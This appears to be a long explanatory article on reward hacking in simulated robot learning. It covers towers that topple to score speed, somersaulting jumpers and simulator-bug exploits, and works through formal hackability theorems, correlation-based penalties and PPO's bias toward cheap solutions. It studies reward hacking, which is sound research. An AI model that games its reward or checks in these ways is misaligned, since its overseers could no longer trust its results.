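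However, the weights change each round as the collection fills up, so the reward for lifting the feet is never fixed. A policy also needs a good task score to stay in the collection. Dharna and colleagues describe the algorithm as rewarding new behaviour instead of success at the task, but Batra and colleagues include the task score at every stage.

### Falling counts as speed

In 1994, Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures whose goal was to maximise a measured score. They were made of connected blocks, with small neural networks that applied forces at the joints. The algorithm changed the body and the network together, so creatures could improve their scores by evolving a different shape.

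Sims wanted creatures that moved over land by pushing with limbs or wriggling like snakes. He scored each one on its average ground speed over ten simulated seconds. According to Lehman and colleagues, the creatures became tall and rigid and fell over. Some added a somersault to keep moving forward.

A simple sum shows why height was worth so much. Suppose a uniform tower of height h tips over without its base slipping. Its centre of mass starts above the base and lands h/2 to one side, so the average speed over ten seconds is

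$$\bar{v} = \frac{h/2}{10} = \frac{h}{20}$$

A tower 10 metres tall averages half a metre per second without a single working joint, and one twice as tall doubles that. Sliding or rolling after the fall adds more. The fall releases energy of mgh/2, and if all of it became forward motion, the tower would reach a speed of

$$v = \sqrt{gh}$$

For the 10-metre tower, that is about 10 metres per second. A real fall would give much less, but even a small part of this energy is a large bonus for a body that does nothing. A longer block can come from a single mutation, whereas a useful leg needs a suitable limb and a network that moves it at the right times.

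Sims kept speed as the measure but changed the test. Before scoring began, the simulator switched off each creature's muscles and let it collapse until its centre of mass stopped sinking, so a tower fell before its speed was measured. The change worked, at least against towers, and later creatures shuffled, hopped or pulled themselves along like inchworms.

The creatures found other tricks too. On his web page about the project, *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, Sims mentions a video of outtakes with unexpected methods of cheating. Lehman and colleagues describe swimmers that quickly twitched small body parts, which exploited errors that built up when the simulator calculated fast motion step by step. They also describe jumpers that knocked two of their own corners together, which triggered a collision bug that threw them into the air. Those tricks would fail outside the simulator, but falling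 over would still work because a real tower also moves sideways when it falls.

Soft robots that Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved some years later show the same contrast. To save computation, their simulator took longer time steps for bodies with fewer cells. The robots shrank to a few cells, and the long steps let them sink into the floor before the simulator detected the collision. The simulator then pushed them back out, which made them vibrate quickly across the ground. Cheney's team fixed this without needing to change the measure, by increasing the damping at the floor, raising the minimum body size and changing how the simulator chose its time step.

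### Two ways to measure a jump

Krčah's jumping creatures are a rare case in which the designer changed the measure and the new one had a worse flaw. *Towards Efficient Evolutionary Design of Autonomous Robots* (Krčah, 2008) introduced an algorithm that evolves a robot's body and neural network together, as Sims had done. Lehman and colleagues describe Krčah's attempt to evolve creatures that jump as high as possible.

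Krčah first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. This usually worked well, producing creatures about 15 centimetres tall that jumped about 7 centimetres off the ground. Occasionally, though, the highest-scoring creature was a tall tower that stood still.

The measure includes the centre of gravity's starting height. If the centre of gravity is halfway up the body, a 15-centimetre creature starts at 7.5 centimetres and reaches 14.5 with a 7-centimetre jump, while a 30-centimetre tower scores 15 without moving.

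In his second attempt, Krčah scored each creature by the greatest height reached by the block that had started closest to the ground. A motionless tower now scored nothing, because its lowest block never left the floor. But some of the new creatures were extremely tall and scored nearly ten times higher than before.

When Krčah watched them, he saw that they were somersaulting instead of jumping. Each had a few large blocks at the top of a long, thin pole. The creature kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and fell head first, so the foot swung up into the air as the body turned over.

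The second measure works only if the block that starts lowest stays at the bottom. When the body turns upside down, that block ends up at the top, at a height roughly equal to the length of the pole. If the tenfold gain is relative to the earlier jumps of 7 centimetres, a pole of about 70 centimetres would account for it. Evolution could raise the score further by lengthening the pole, which is much simpler than producing a stronger jump.

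Under the first measure, a tower gained nothing by toppling, because its centre of gravity only went down. The repaired measure rewarded the somersault but kept the original weakness, since a long body still scored well, now by turning over instead of standing up.

Sims had scored his own jumpers on the height of whichever part was lowest at that moment, which would have excluded both tricks. A tower scores zero on this measure, and so does a somersaulting pole for most of its fall, because its head is near the floor while its foot is in the air. Krčah could also have subtracted the starting height of the centre of gravity, although a creature could then score by starting folded up and unfolding. Lehman and colleagues don't say whether he tried a third measure.

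Krčah could not see the problem from the scores alone, because a tenfold improvement looked like success. This case supports Lehman and colleagues' recommendation that researchers regularly watch what their simulated solutions do.

### Stairs, faulty sensors and real robots

Recent research on legged robots offers milder examples. *Experience-Learning Inspired Two-Step Reward Method for Efficient Legged Locomotion Learning* (2024) set out to train a simulated six-legged robot to climb stairs with a natural, regular gait. The basic reward measured how well the robot followed speed and turning commands, with the usual penalties to keep its motion smooth. On stairs with 20-centimetre steps, the robot followed its commands but kept its body low and swung two of its legs irregularly, somewhat like a bounding animal.

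The researchers then added a reward based on experience with a tripod gait, in which three legs support the robot while the other three swing. With this reward, the robot kept a regular tripod gait on the same stairs and followed its commands with very little error. The researchers also demonstrated a regular trot on a physical Go1, a small four-legged robot.

The irregular gait looks more like a local optimum than a reward hack. The regular gait followed the commands well enough to suggest that it would also have scored well on the basic reward, so the irregular gait had no obvious advantage.

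A speed reward has a more serious weakness if it relies on a sensor that the robot can disturb. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) describes two simulated tasks with this fault. In one, a running cheetah has a downward-facing camera that estimates speed from the movement of the ground. Such a sensor can overestimate speed when it gets too close to the floor. The task imitates this error by adding a bonus whenever the cheetah runs fast with its front tip very low, and the bonus grows as the tip drops.

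The second task imitates a motion sensor that goes wrong under hard impacts. When the robot moves faster than 3.5 and the total contact force exceeds 400, in the simulator's units, it receives ten times the contact force as extra reward. A single hard landing at speed therefore earns more than 4,000 extra points, which strongly encourages stamping. The researchers judged performance by the reward without the bonus.

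These faults are plausible, but the researchers added them deliberately to test a method meant to prevent reward hacking. They also made the faults hard to trigger by accident, since random movements rarely combine high speed with the right posture or impact. The tasks show how a robot could exploit its own sensor errors, but they aren't evidence that a physical robot has done so. Well-documented cases on real hardware are hard to find.

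An older experiment on physical robots had an unexpected result that wasn't a hack. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved controllers for small two-wheeled robots that had to reach a light. They wondered whether evolution would find the textbook solution of making small corrections to the robot's heading. Many robots instead spun towards the light in loops, and some drove into it backwards.

Lehman and colleagues report that spinning kept working at high motor speeds, coped better with differences between individual robots and got stuck in corners less often. It was also much easier to find, because a very wide range of controller settings makes the robot spin, while the textbook solution needs a delicate balance. Since the easy solution was also the better one here, nobody had to fix anything.

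### Why these stories can't give a rate

Most of these cases come from two collections of anecdotes. Lehman and colleagues used mailing lists for digital evolution researchers to ask for stories. They received 90 submissions and chose 32 for what they call a "greatest hits" collection. The people behind each chosen story became co-authors. Dharna and colleagues gathered 16 of their 26 anecdotes from the scientists involved and the other ten from papers, interviews and blog posts. They mostly left out experiments staged to see whether an AI system would misbehave.

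First-hand accounts are good evidence that something happened. One falling tower is enough to prove that a measure of ground speed can reward falling. But we can't calculate how often exploits occur, because neither collection gives the number of training runs in which someone could have noticed one. The same 32 stories could have come from a field where one run in ten goes wrong or one in ten thousand.

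The selection could make such exploits look more or less common than they are. People remember and submit funny stories, and editors choose the best of them, so a collection contains far more spectacular exploits than ordinary research does. But Lehman and colleagues point out that researchers usually fix such problems and publish only the final, successful experiment. A robot that drags one leg because of a badly chosen reward weight is unlikely to appear in either a collection or a published paper.

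Lehman and colleagues suggest surveying how often researchers are surprised, but admit that the survey would still depend on self-reports. Surprise is also a poor proxy for exploitation, because an experienced designer who expects a tower won't be surprised by one, even though the measure that produced it is just as flawed.

Dharna and colleagues draw too strong a conclusion from comparing the hip slider with the elbow walker. They argue that evolution and reinforcement learning routinely find similar exploits, and that this supports the view that mischief is the rule in AI rather than the exception. But the designers of both searches set out to fill as many combinations of foot contact as possible, including the strange ones, which ordinary training for speed doesn't do. The accounts aren't fully independent either, since Jeff Clune is a co-author of the hexapod study and of both collections.

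| Case | Wanted | Measured | Result | Change and outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-legged robot | Many different fast gaits | Speed, with gaits sorted by foot contact | Walked on its elbows | None reported; a valid gait |
| Humanoid | Many different good gaits | Progress, stability and energy, with gaits sorted by foot contact | Slid on its hips | None reported; the usual height limit would have prevented it |
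| Sims's creatures | Active movement over land | Average ground speed | Grew tall and fell over | Bodies collapsed before scoring; creatures then crawled and hopped |
| Krčah's jumpers, first measure | High jumps | Peak height of the centre of gravity | Small jumps and some motionless towers | New measure; somersaults |
| Krčah's jumpers, second measure | High jumps | Peak height of the block that started lowest | Somersaulting poles | None reported |
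| Six-legged robot on stairs | A natural, regular gait | Following commands, with penalties for rough motion | Low body and irregular steps | Extra reward based on a tripod gait; regular steps |

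## When a proxy reward can be exploited

Krčah found out that his second jump measure was worse than his first by watching the creatures it produced. A designer would rather know before training whether a proxy is safe to optimise. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, made that question precise. They call a proxy unhackable if raising the expected proxy return can never lower the expected true return. It is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

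$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') > J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi') < J_{\text{true}}(\pi)$$

Here J is the expected return, the average over all the ways an episode could turn out by chance. A proxy is hackable if it and the true reward rank even one pair of policies in opposite orders. A tie on either reward doesn't count, so a proxy can fail to distinguish a good policy from a bad one and still be unhackable. The definition ignores how likely an optimiser is to move from π to π′, because deep reinforcement learning is too poorly understood for anyone to predict the optimiser's path.

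### A robot that cleans three rooms

Skalse and colleagues illustrate the definition with a household robot that chooses which of three rooms to clean. Each clean room is worth one point of true reward, which they write as [1, 1, 1] for the attic, bedroom and kitchen. Suppose the designer leaves out two rooms and pays only for the attic, [1, 0, 0], or leaves out one and pays for the attic and bedroom, [1, 1, 0]. The robot has eight possible choices:

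| Rooms cleaned | True reward [1, 1, 1] | Proxy [1, 0, 0] | Proxy [1, 1, 0] |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Attic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bedroom | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Kitchen | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Attic and bedroom | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Attic and kitchen | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Bedroom and kitchen | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| All three | 3 | 1 | 2 |

A proxy that rewards only attic cleaning is hackable because it misranks one of the 28 pairs. It gives 1 for cleaning the attic and 0 for cleaning the other two rooms, although the true reward for cleaning those two rooms is twice as high. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom misranks no pair, so it is unhackable.

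It only just passes, though. If the kitchen were worth 1.01 points, cleaning only the kitchen would be better than cleaning only the attic but would still earn no proxy reward. As a rule of thumb, Skalse and colleagues suggest that a designer can safely leave out details if together they matter less than any single detail that stays in.

Ignoring differences in value carries a similar risk. If the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2 points, a proxy that gives one point for each is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 points instead of 2, the same proxy becomes hackable, because the attic and bedroom together earn more proxy reward than the kitchen alone, even though they are worth only 2.5 points.

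### Why almost every proxy is hackable

The table assumes that the robot always makes the same choice, but PPO usually trains stochastic policies, which give each action a probability. The proxy [1, 1, 0] is safe for the eight fixed choices but hackable once stochastic policies are allowed. Suppose the robot rolls a die each day, cleans the whole house on a six and otherwise does nothing. Its expected true reward is 0.5, and its expected proxy reward is 0.33. A robot that cleans only the kitchen every day earns a true reward of 1 and a proxy reward of 0. The first robot therefore scores higher on the proxy even though it cleans less on average.

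A similar trick works against almost any proxy. It uses mixtures, in which a robot picks either the best or the worst policy at random at the start of each episode. For any other policy, one mixture matches its true return and one matches its proxy return. If these two mixtures differ, one halfway between them scores above the policy on one reward and below it on the other. The kitchen robot's true return matches that of cleaning everything a third of the time, and its proxy return matches that of never cleaning, so a robot that cleans everything a sixth of the time forms a misranked pair with it. A proxy avoids this problem only if the two mixtures are the same for every policy, which means that it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does.

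The trick needs a robot that can make a random choice and stick to it. Most trained policies choose afresh at every step, based on the current state alone. In a corridor, a robot that tosses a coin at each step to go left or right will dither around the middle, which is very different from picking one end and walking there. Skalse and colleagues therefore prove their main theorem geometrically:

1. Count how often a policy takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. Its return is the sum of these visit counts multiplied by the rewards, which makes the return linear in the visit counts:

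$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} F^{\pi}(s,a)\,R(s,a)$$

2. Treat each policy's list of visit counts as a point in space. If the policy's action probabilities can all vary a little, the points fill a region with volume.
3. Because the return is linear, all points with the same true return as a given policy lie on a flat sheet through that policy's point. The points with the same proxy return also lie on a flat sheet through it.
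4. If the two sheets cross, they cut the surrounding space into four wedges. In one of these, the proxy return is higher and the true return lower. The region has volume, so some policy lies in that wedge, and the proxy is hackable.
5. For an unhackable proxy the sheets must therefore coincide, with both returns rising on the same side. Linearity then extends this agreement from the small region to all the policies under consideration.

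Over the set of all stochastic policies, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if one of them is trivial, meaning that every policy gets the same return from it, or the two are equivalent, meaning that they rank all policies identically. Skalse and colleagues mention only a constant reward in their abstract, but equivalent rewards matter too. For example, doubling every value of a reward doesn't change how it ranks policies.

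The theorem still applies if we consider only policies with a high proxy return, which are the ones training should keep, because the set of all policies within some small distance of the best proxy return has volume. It also applies to policies that are almost deterministic. The proof assumes a finite number of states and actions, so it doesn't cover a real robot with continuous joint angles.

### Choosing from a finite list

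If the designer instead allows only a finite list of policies, such as the cleaning robot's eight fixed choices, Skalse and colleagues prove that every true reward has an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it. They gradually change the true reward into its opposite. Two policies must tie before their ranking can flip, and the reward at the first tie is the required proxy.

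*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a small error in this result. Skalse and colleagues required only two policies with different visit counts. But with just two policies, a proxy can only match the true reward's ranking, reverse it or rank the policies equally, which makes it equivalent, hackable or trivial respectively. The corrected theorem requires that the policies' visit counts don't all lie on one line.

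Even the corrected theorem has limited practical use. It guarantees that some unhackable proxy exists, but the construction starts from the true reward, which the designer doesn't have. A list of policies also grows quickly, since an environment with only 20 states and two actions has more than a million deterministic policies.

The same paper extends the impossibility result to simulators. Errors in a simulator's physics can misrank two policies even if the reward is perfect. The proof uses small adjustments to a policy's action probabilities. If some adjustment raises the return in the simulator but lowers it in reality, the simulator misranks a pair of policies. If the same adjustments always raise both returns, the simulator and reality rank all policies identically. This argument gives Skalse and colleagues' theorem as a special case and shows that flawed simulators are almost always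 exploitable when the set of policies is large. For finite lists of policies, the conditions that guarantee an unhackable proxy reward don't guarantee an unexploitable simulator.

### Is the definition too strict?

If nearly every proxy is hackable, we learn little about a particular proxy by knowing that it is hackable. The reward that made ANYmal trot and a reward that makes a robot lie on its back are both almost certainly hackable in this sense.

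Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is "arguably too strict" and that a hackable proxy is far from guaranteed to be hacked. The definition is symmetric, so a behaviour with a low proxy reward and a very high true reward counts against the proxy as much as the reverse. In their example, a robot learning to wash dishes could in principle solve climate change instead, but no amount of training on dishes will lead it to do so. The definition also classes a proxy as hackable for a trivial misranking of two terrible policies. They suggest ignoring differences in true reward below some threshold, or weighting each misranked pair by how likely it is to come up in training.

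They defend the symmetry in one case, where a simple behaviour with low proxy reward and high true reward may turn up early in training and persuade the designer to trust the proxy. Further optimisation may then replace that behaviour with a worse one.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) states a theorem that, as optimisation of the proxy gets stronger, the average true reward either moves in one direction throughout or turns exactly once. The theorem's only assumption about the true reward is that it is bounded, which looks too weak to support this conclusion. Suppose the proxy scores form a bell curve that shifts upwards as optimisation gets stronger, while the true reward rises and falls in waves as the proxy score increases. The average true reward will then also rise and fall many times. A single turning point is plausible when the true reward itself first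 rises and then falls as the proxy score increases, but that is an extra assumption about the task.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, object that Skalse and colleagues' condition is too restrictive to identify a reasonable proxy. If a designer optimised the exact opposite of the true reward, the result would be bad, but few people would call it reward hacking, because the opposite reward was never a stand-in for the true one. They also want a threshold, so that a mediocre result doesn't count as hacking merely because a better one was possible.

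### Correlation under a base policy

Laidlaw and colleagues define both proxy rewards and reward hacking relative to a base policy, an existing policy that behaves acceptably, such as a model of ordinary human driving. A proxy is a reward that correlates positively (r > 0) with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. The proxy is hackable if this happens with a policy that achieves the highest possible proxy return.

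In their traffic simulation, a few computer-controlled cars share a road with human drivers. The true reward is shorter commutes, and the proxy is the average speed of all cars. Under normal driving, a higher average speed means shorter commutes. But a car trained on the proxy learned to stop permanently on the on-ramp to a highway. The cars behind it could never finish their commutes, but those already on the highway no longer had to slow down for merging traffic, so the average speed rose.

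Rewarding air time shows how the two definitions differ. In the example below, which uses invented numbers, the proxy gives one point per second for each foot off the ground, and the true reward measures the quality of the walking.

| Invented gait | Proxy, points a second | True reward, points a second | Share of the base policy's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle | 0.8 | 2 | 30% |
| Hurried trot | 1.6 | 5 | 40% |
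| Steady trot | 2.0 | 8 | 30% |
| Lying on its back | 4.0 | 0 | 0% |

This proxy is hackable under both definitions. Lying down gets the highest proxy reward and the lowest true reward of any gait, so the proxy misranks three of the six pairs. The base policy averages 5 points of true reward, while the optimised robot gets 0.

Suppose a termination condition rules out lying down. Under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, the proxy is no longer hackable, because its best policy is the steady trot, which earns 8 points of true reward. Under Skalse and colleagues' definition, it is unhackable only if the robot has to pick one gait. A robot that trots steadily 60 per cent of the time and shuffles for the rest averages 1.52 on the proxy and 5.6 on the true reward. A constant hurried trot scores higher on the proxy, at 1.6, but lower on the true reward, at 5, so the proxy is hackable if the robot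 can mix gaits. Few designers would care about this pair of policies, because training on the proxy leads to the steady trot.

This definition works only if the base policy is decent. If the base policy is an untrained network, lying on its back is no worse than the starting point, so it doesn't count as hacking. The definition therefore suits Sims's creatures less well than cases in which training improves a policy that already works, as it usually does with language models.

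Laidlaw and colleagues' definition also allows proofs that a proxy is not hackable. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives one for its corrected proxy. Under Skalse and colleagues' definition, the corrected proxy would have to reproduce the true ranking exactly to be unhackable across all stochastic policies.

### Why the correlation breaks

In the invented table, the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of 0.98 under the base policy. The base policy never lies down, so the correlation would still be 0.98 if the true reward for lying down were minus a thousand. The optimiser, however, searches for high proxy rewards, and lying down has the highest.

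The problem would be detectable if the base policy occasionally made the mistake. If it spent 1 per cent of its time on its back instead of trotting steadily, the correlation would drop to 0.75.

Manheim and Garrabrant's four variants of Goodhart's law help separate the causes. The regressional variant comes from noise. If the proxy is walking quality plus some measurement error, the gait with the highest score is likely to be good but also to have benefited from the error. The loss is usually modest, and better sensors reduce it. Lying down is an example of the extremal variant, in which optimisation reaches conditions where the usual relationship between the proxy and walking quality no longer holds. Better sensors would not help, because the feet really are in the air.

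In the causal variant, the intended behaviour raises the proxy, but raising the proxy in another way doesn't produce the behaviour. Good walking lifts the feet, but a robot hobbling along with one leg tucked up would also lift a foot without walking well. The adversarial variant requires someone else with their own goals, as with the NetHack teams that built programs around the competition's scoring rule.

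### How much of the gain is real

Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound on the true improvement for any policy that visits only states and actions the base policy also visits:

$$\text{true gain} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\Big(\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2}\Big)$$

Each gain is the difference between the two policies' discounted average reward per step, measured in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy. The last quantity, χ², measures how far the new policy's visits have moved from the base policy's:

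$$\chi^2 = \sum_{s,a}\frac{\big(\mu_\pi(s,a)-\mu_{\text{base}}(s,a)\big)^2}{\mu_{\text{base}}(s,a)}$$

where μ is the share of discounted time that a policy spends on each state and action.

The derivation of the bound puts both rewards on a common scale, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base policy, and then subtracts r times the true reward from the proxy. The remainder is the part of the proxy that the true reward doesn't explain, and its variance is 1 − r². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a change in visits can shift the average of any quantity by at most that quantity's standard deviation times √χ². At most √((1 − r²)χ²) of the proxy gain can therefore be spurious, and the rest must come from the true reward.

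If each of the invented gaits is treated as a single state, switching to a permanent steady trot raises the proxy by 1.09 standard deviations, of which at most 0.32 can be spurious. The bound guarantees a true gain of at least 1.85 points a second, and the actual gain is 3. There is no guarantee for lying down, because the base policy never does it and χ² is therefore infinite.

States that the base policy rarely visits are almost as bad. A policy that spends all its time in a state where the base policy spends 1 per cent of its time has a χ² divergence of 99 from the base policy. Even if the proxy and true rewards have a correlation of 0.99, up to 1.4 standard deviations of the new policy's proxy gain could be spurious.

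A weaker correlation gives a weaker guarantee, despite the factor 1/r, because the proxy gain can't exceed √χ². The guaranteed gain is at most 0.5√χ² when r is 0.8, and 0.15√χ² when r is 0.3. In some environments, the bound never rises above zero even though some policy improves on the base policy in both rewards. A designer who trusts only the bound would then stay with the base policy, which is safe, and miss that improvement.

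Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, calculate the worst true reward that is still consistent with the correlation and train against that. Their bound, in the same units, is

$$\text{true gain} \;\ge\; r\cdot\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - (\text{proxy gain})^2}$$

The bound already accounts for the shift in visits that produces the proxy gain, so only the remaining shift can cause an undetected loss of true reward. For the steady trot, this raises the guarantee from 1.85 to 1.98 points. Liu and colleagues report that their method achieves better worst-case returns than Laidlaw and colleagues' method in five environments, though their method also optimises worst-case return. Neither bound covers states that the base policy never visits, where the true reward could be arbitrarily bad.

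### A penalty for unfamiliar states

The bound suggests a training objective, which is the proxy return minus a penalty for moving away from the base policy's visits:

$$\text{proxy return} - \lambda\sqrt{\chi^2}, \qquad \lambda = \sigma\sqrt{1-r^2}$$

The return is again a discounted average per step, and σ is the proxy's standard deviation under the base policy. The less the proxy correlates with the true reward, the larger the penalty. A realistic simulator has too many states to list, so Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network to tell the new policy's steps from the base policy's. Its output estimates the ratio of how often the new policy visits a given state and action to how often the base policy does. They subtract a penalty from the reward wherever that ratio is high, run PPO on the adjusted reward, and repeat.

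Developers of language models already use a similar penalty, but it compares the probabilities of actions and uses a different measure, KL divergence, which grows more slowly for unusual behaviour. Comparing actions is equivalent to comparing visits when a chatbot gives a single answer to a prompt, but not over many steps, because small changes in action add up. Suppose a robot is in a good state that it can't return to after leaving, and each step is discounted by 0.99. If it has a 1 per cent chance of leaving at each step, it spends about half its discounted time there. At 2 per cent, this falls to about a third, although its actions have barely changed. Laidlaw and colleagues use an example like this to prove that almost no penalty on actions is guaranteed to prevent hacking in every environment.

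They tested the penalties in the traffic simulation and four other environments. In the pandemic simulation, the policy sets lockdown rules, and the proxy leaves out their political downsides. In the glucose simulation, the policy gives insulin to a diabetic patient, and the proxy prioritises keeping the cost of insulin low. In the language model environment, the proxy is a small reward model, and a much larger one stands in for the true reward. In the tomato grid, a robot earns proxy reward for standing in a sprinkler because all the plants look watered from there.

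The table gives the median true reward over five training runs. Higher is better, so for negative numbers closer to zero is better.

| Environment | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on visits | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
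| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not run |
| Tomato grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, the true reward fell below the base policy's in all five environments. That supports the definition less than it seems to, because Laidlaw and colleagues chose environments with known hacks and tuned the training to make hacking occur. The comparison between penalties is more informative. The penalty on visits did better than the penalty on actions in every environment where the two differ. For glucose, the penalty on actions did worse than the base policy.

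The penalty on visits can also limit improvement, by amounts that vary a great deal. If training on the true reward is taken as the limit, the penalty achieved more than four-fifths of the possible improvement over the base policy for traffic and glucose, but only about a ninth for the pandemic. In the tomato grid, it did better than training on the true reward, so the true-reward run can't have found the best policy.

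These figures use the best value of λ for each method, which Laidlaw and colleagues needed the true reward to identify. A designer who has only the proxy can't choose λ this way, and a poor choice can make the result much worse. In the traffic simulation, a λ of 0.00004 gave the −1.15 in the table, while a λ a quarter as large gave −54.35, almost as bad as no penalty. A cautious default, based on the formula for λ, is to assume that the correlation is close to zero and use the largest penalty. With that setting, the penalty on visits still improved on the base policy in traffic, at −1.85, and roughly matched it in the pandemic simulation, at −12.20.

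## Why PPO tends to find the cheap solution first

Almost every proxy has an exploit, but a robot will only use it if training finds it. PPO finds some behaviours much sooner than others, and the early ones tend to be cheap solutions, which earn the proxy reward with less coordination, effort or exploration than the intended behaviour needs. This is largely because PPO learns only from what its robots have already done.

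### One PPO update

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced PPO as a loop:

1. The current policy controls many simulated robots for a short time. For each motor, the network outputs the centre of a bell curve, and the command is a random draw from that curve, so the robots all move slightly differently.
2. PPO estimates how much better or worse each action turned out than expected. This estimate is the action's advantage.
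3. PPO adjusts the network so that actions with a positive advantage become more likely and actions with a negative advantage less likely, within limits.
4. PPO throws the data away and starts again with the new policy.

Sabatini and colleagues ran this loop with 8,192 robots and 24 steps per robot, so each update used about 197,000 steps of data but covered less than half a second per robot.

The advantage estimate relies on a second network, the critic, which predicts the discounted reward V still to come from a given state. At each step, the surprise δ is the reward plus the new (discounted) prediction, minus the old prediction. The advantage adds up the surprises from that step onwards, with shrinking weights:

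$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t), \qquad \hat A_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

Sabatini and colleagues set γ to 0.99 and λ to 0.95, so a surprise half a second later has 22 per cent of the weight of an immediate one.

PPO then maximises the clipped objective

$$L = \mathbb{E}_t\big[\min\big(\rho_t \hat A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)\big], \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

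where ρ is the ratio between an action's new and old probability, and ε is usually 0.2. Once a good action is 1.2 times as likely as before, making it still more likely gains nothing in this update. For a bad action the limit is 0.8. The minimum makes the limit one-sided. If the update has accidentally made a good action less likely, the objective still gives the full incentive to reverse that.

Clipping removes the incentive for large policy changes but doesn't strictly cap them. It still has a large effect on performance. Schulman and colleagues tested several versions of PPO on seven simulated robot tasks, scoring the untrained policy 0 and the best result on each task 1. PPO averaged 0.82 with ε at 0.2 and −0.39 without clipping. Small steps are therefore part of why PPO works, even though they favour behaviours close to what the robots already do.

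PPO's objective averages only over actions the robots took. If no robot has taken a proper step, no term in the objective raises the probability of taking one. Walking might still become more likely as a side effect, because all behaviours share one network, but the update contains no information that walking would earn a high reward.

### Three behaviours in competition

Suppose a robot picks one complete behaviour at the start of each episode. It does nothing with a probability of about 99 per cent, for a reward of 0. It uses an exploit with a probability of 1 per cent, for a reward of 1, and it walks with a probability of one in a million, for a reward of 1.1. Walking earns the highest proxy reward, so a perfect optimiser would end up choosing it.

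The replicator equation is a simple model of how these probabilities change. It comes from evolutionary game theory, where it describes a population in which successful types multiply:

$$\frac{dp_i}{dt} = p_i\,(r_i - \bar r), \qquad\text{so}\qquad p_i(t) \propto p_i(0)\,e^{r_i t}$$

Here r̄ is the average reward. The equation is also an idealised form of natural policy gradient, a training method that measures step size by how much the step changes the policy's probabilities. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) notes that the natural gradient gives exactly this equation, while the ordinary gradient gives only a similar one.

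| Training time | Nothing | Exploit | Walking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 1% | 0.0001% |
| 5 | 40% | 60% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 0.4% | 99.5% | 0.03% |
| 50 | almost 0% | 98.5% | 1.5% |
| 92 | almost 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 140 | almost 0% | 0.8% | 99.2% |

The exploit overtakes doing nothing after about 4.6 time units, and walking overtakes the exploit only after about 92. That second wait depends on the exploit's head start and on walking's lead in reward:

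$$t = \frac{\ln\big(p_{\text{exploit}}(0)/p_{\text{walk}}(0)\big)}{r_{\text{walk}} - r_{\text{exploit}}} = \frac{\ln 10{,}000}{0.1} \approx 92$$

The wait depends on the logarithm of the head start, so making walking a hundred times more likely initially only halves the wait, to 46. Raising the reward for walking from 1.1 to 2 instead cuts the wait to about 9. A designer who rewards walking only slightly more than the exploit may therefore never see the agent walk, even though the reward favours walking.

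The learning curve would also mislead most people into concluding that training had finished, because the average reward rises only from 0.996 to 1.001 between times 10 and 50.

### How ordinary gradients slow walking down

A policy that chooses from a list usually keeps a score θ for each option and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which makes each probability proportional to e^θ. The natural gradient changes each score at a rate of r − r̄. The ordinary gradient has an extra factor:

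$$\frac{d\theta_i}{dt} = p_i\,(r_i - \bar r)$$

The probability of an unlikely option therefore rises slowly because the option is unlikely. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) shows that in tasks with many states, the rate also depends on how often the policy visits the state. A good action is therefore learned especially slowly when it is unlikely and its state is rarely visited.

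With this factor, the exploit in the example overtakes doing nothing after about 54 time units instead of 4.6, and walking overtakes doing nothing after roughly 165 billion time units instead of 92.

The wait is this long because the exploit's score keeps rising as well. Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, call this self-trapping. As long as a few robots still do nothing, the average reward stays slightly below 1, so the exploit counts as better than average and its score rises at nearly full speed. Walking has the larger advantage, but its tiny probability cancels almost all of it. Near the exploit, walking gains ground only if

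$$\frac{p_{\text{walk}}}{p_{\text{nothing}}} \ge \frac{r_{\text{exploit}} - r_{\text{nothing}}}{2\,(r_{\text{walk}} - r_{\text{exploit}})} = 5$$

At the start of training, walking is about a million times less likely than doing nothing. The condition also means that if the worst behaviour earned −9 instead of 0, the threshold would be 50, because a large penalty on the worst behaviour keeps the exploit's reward above average for longer.

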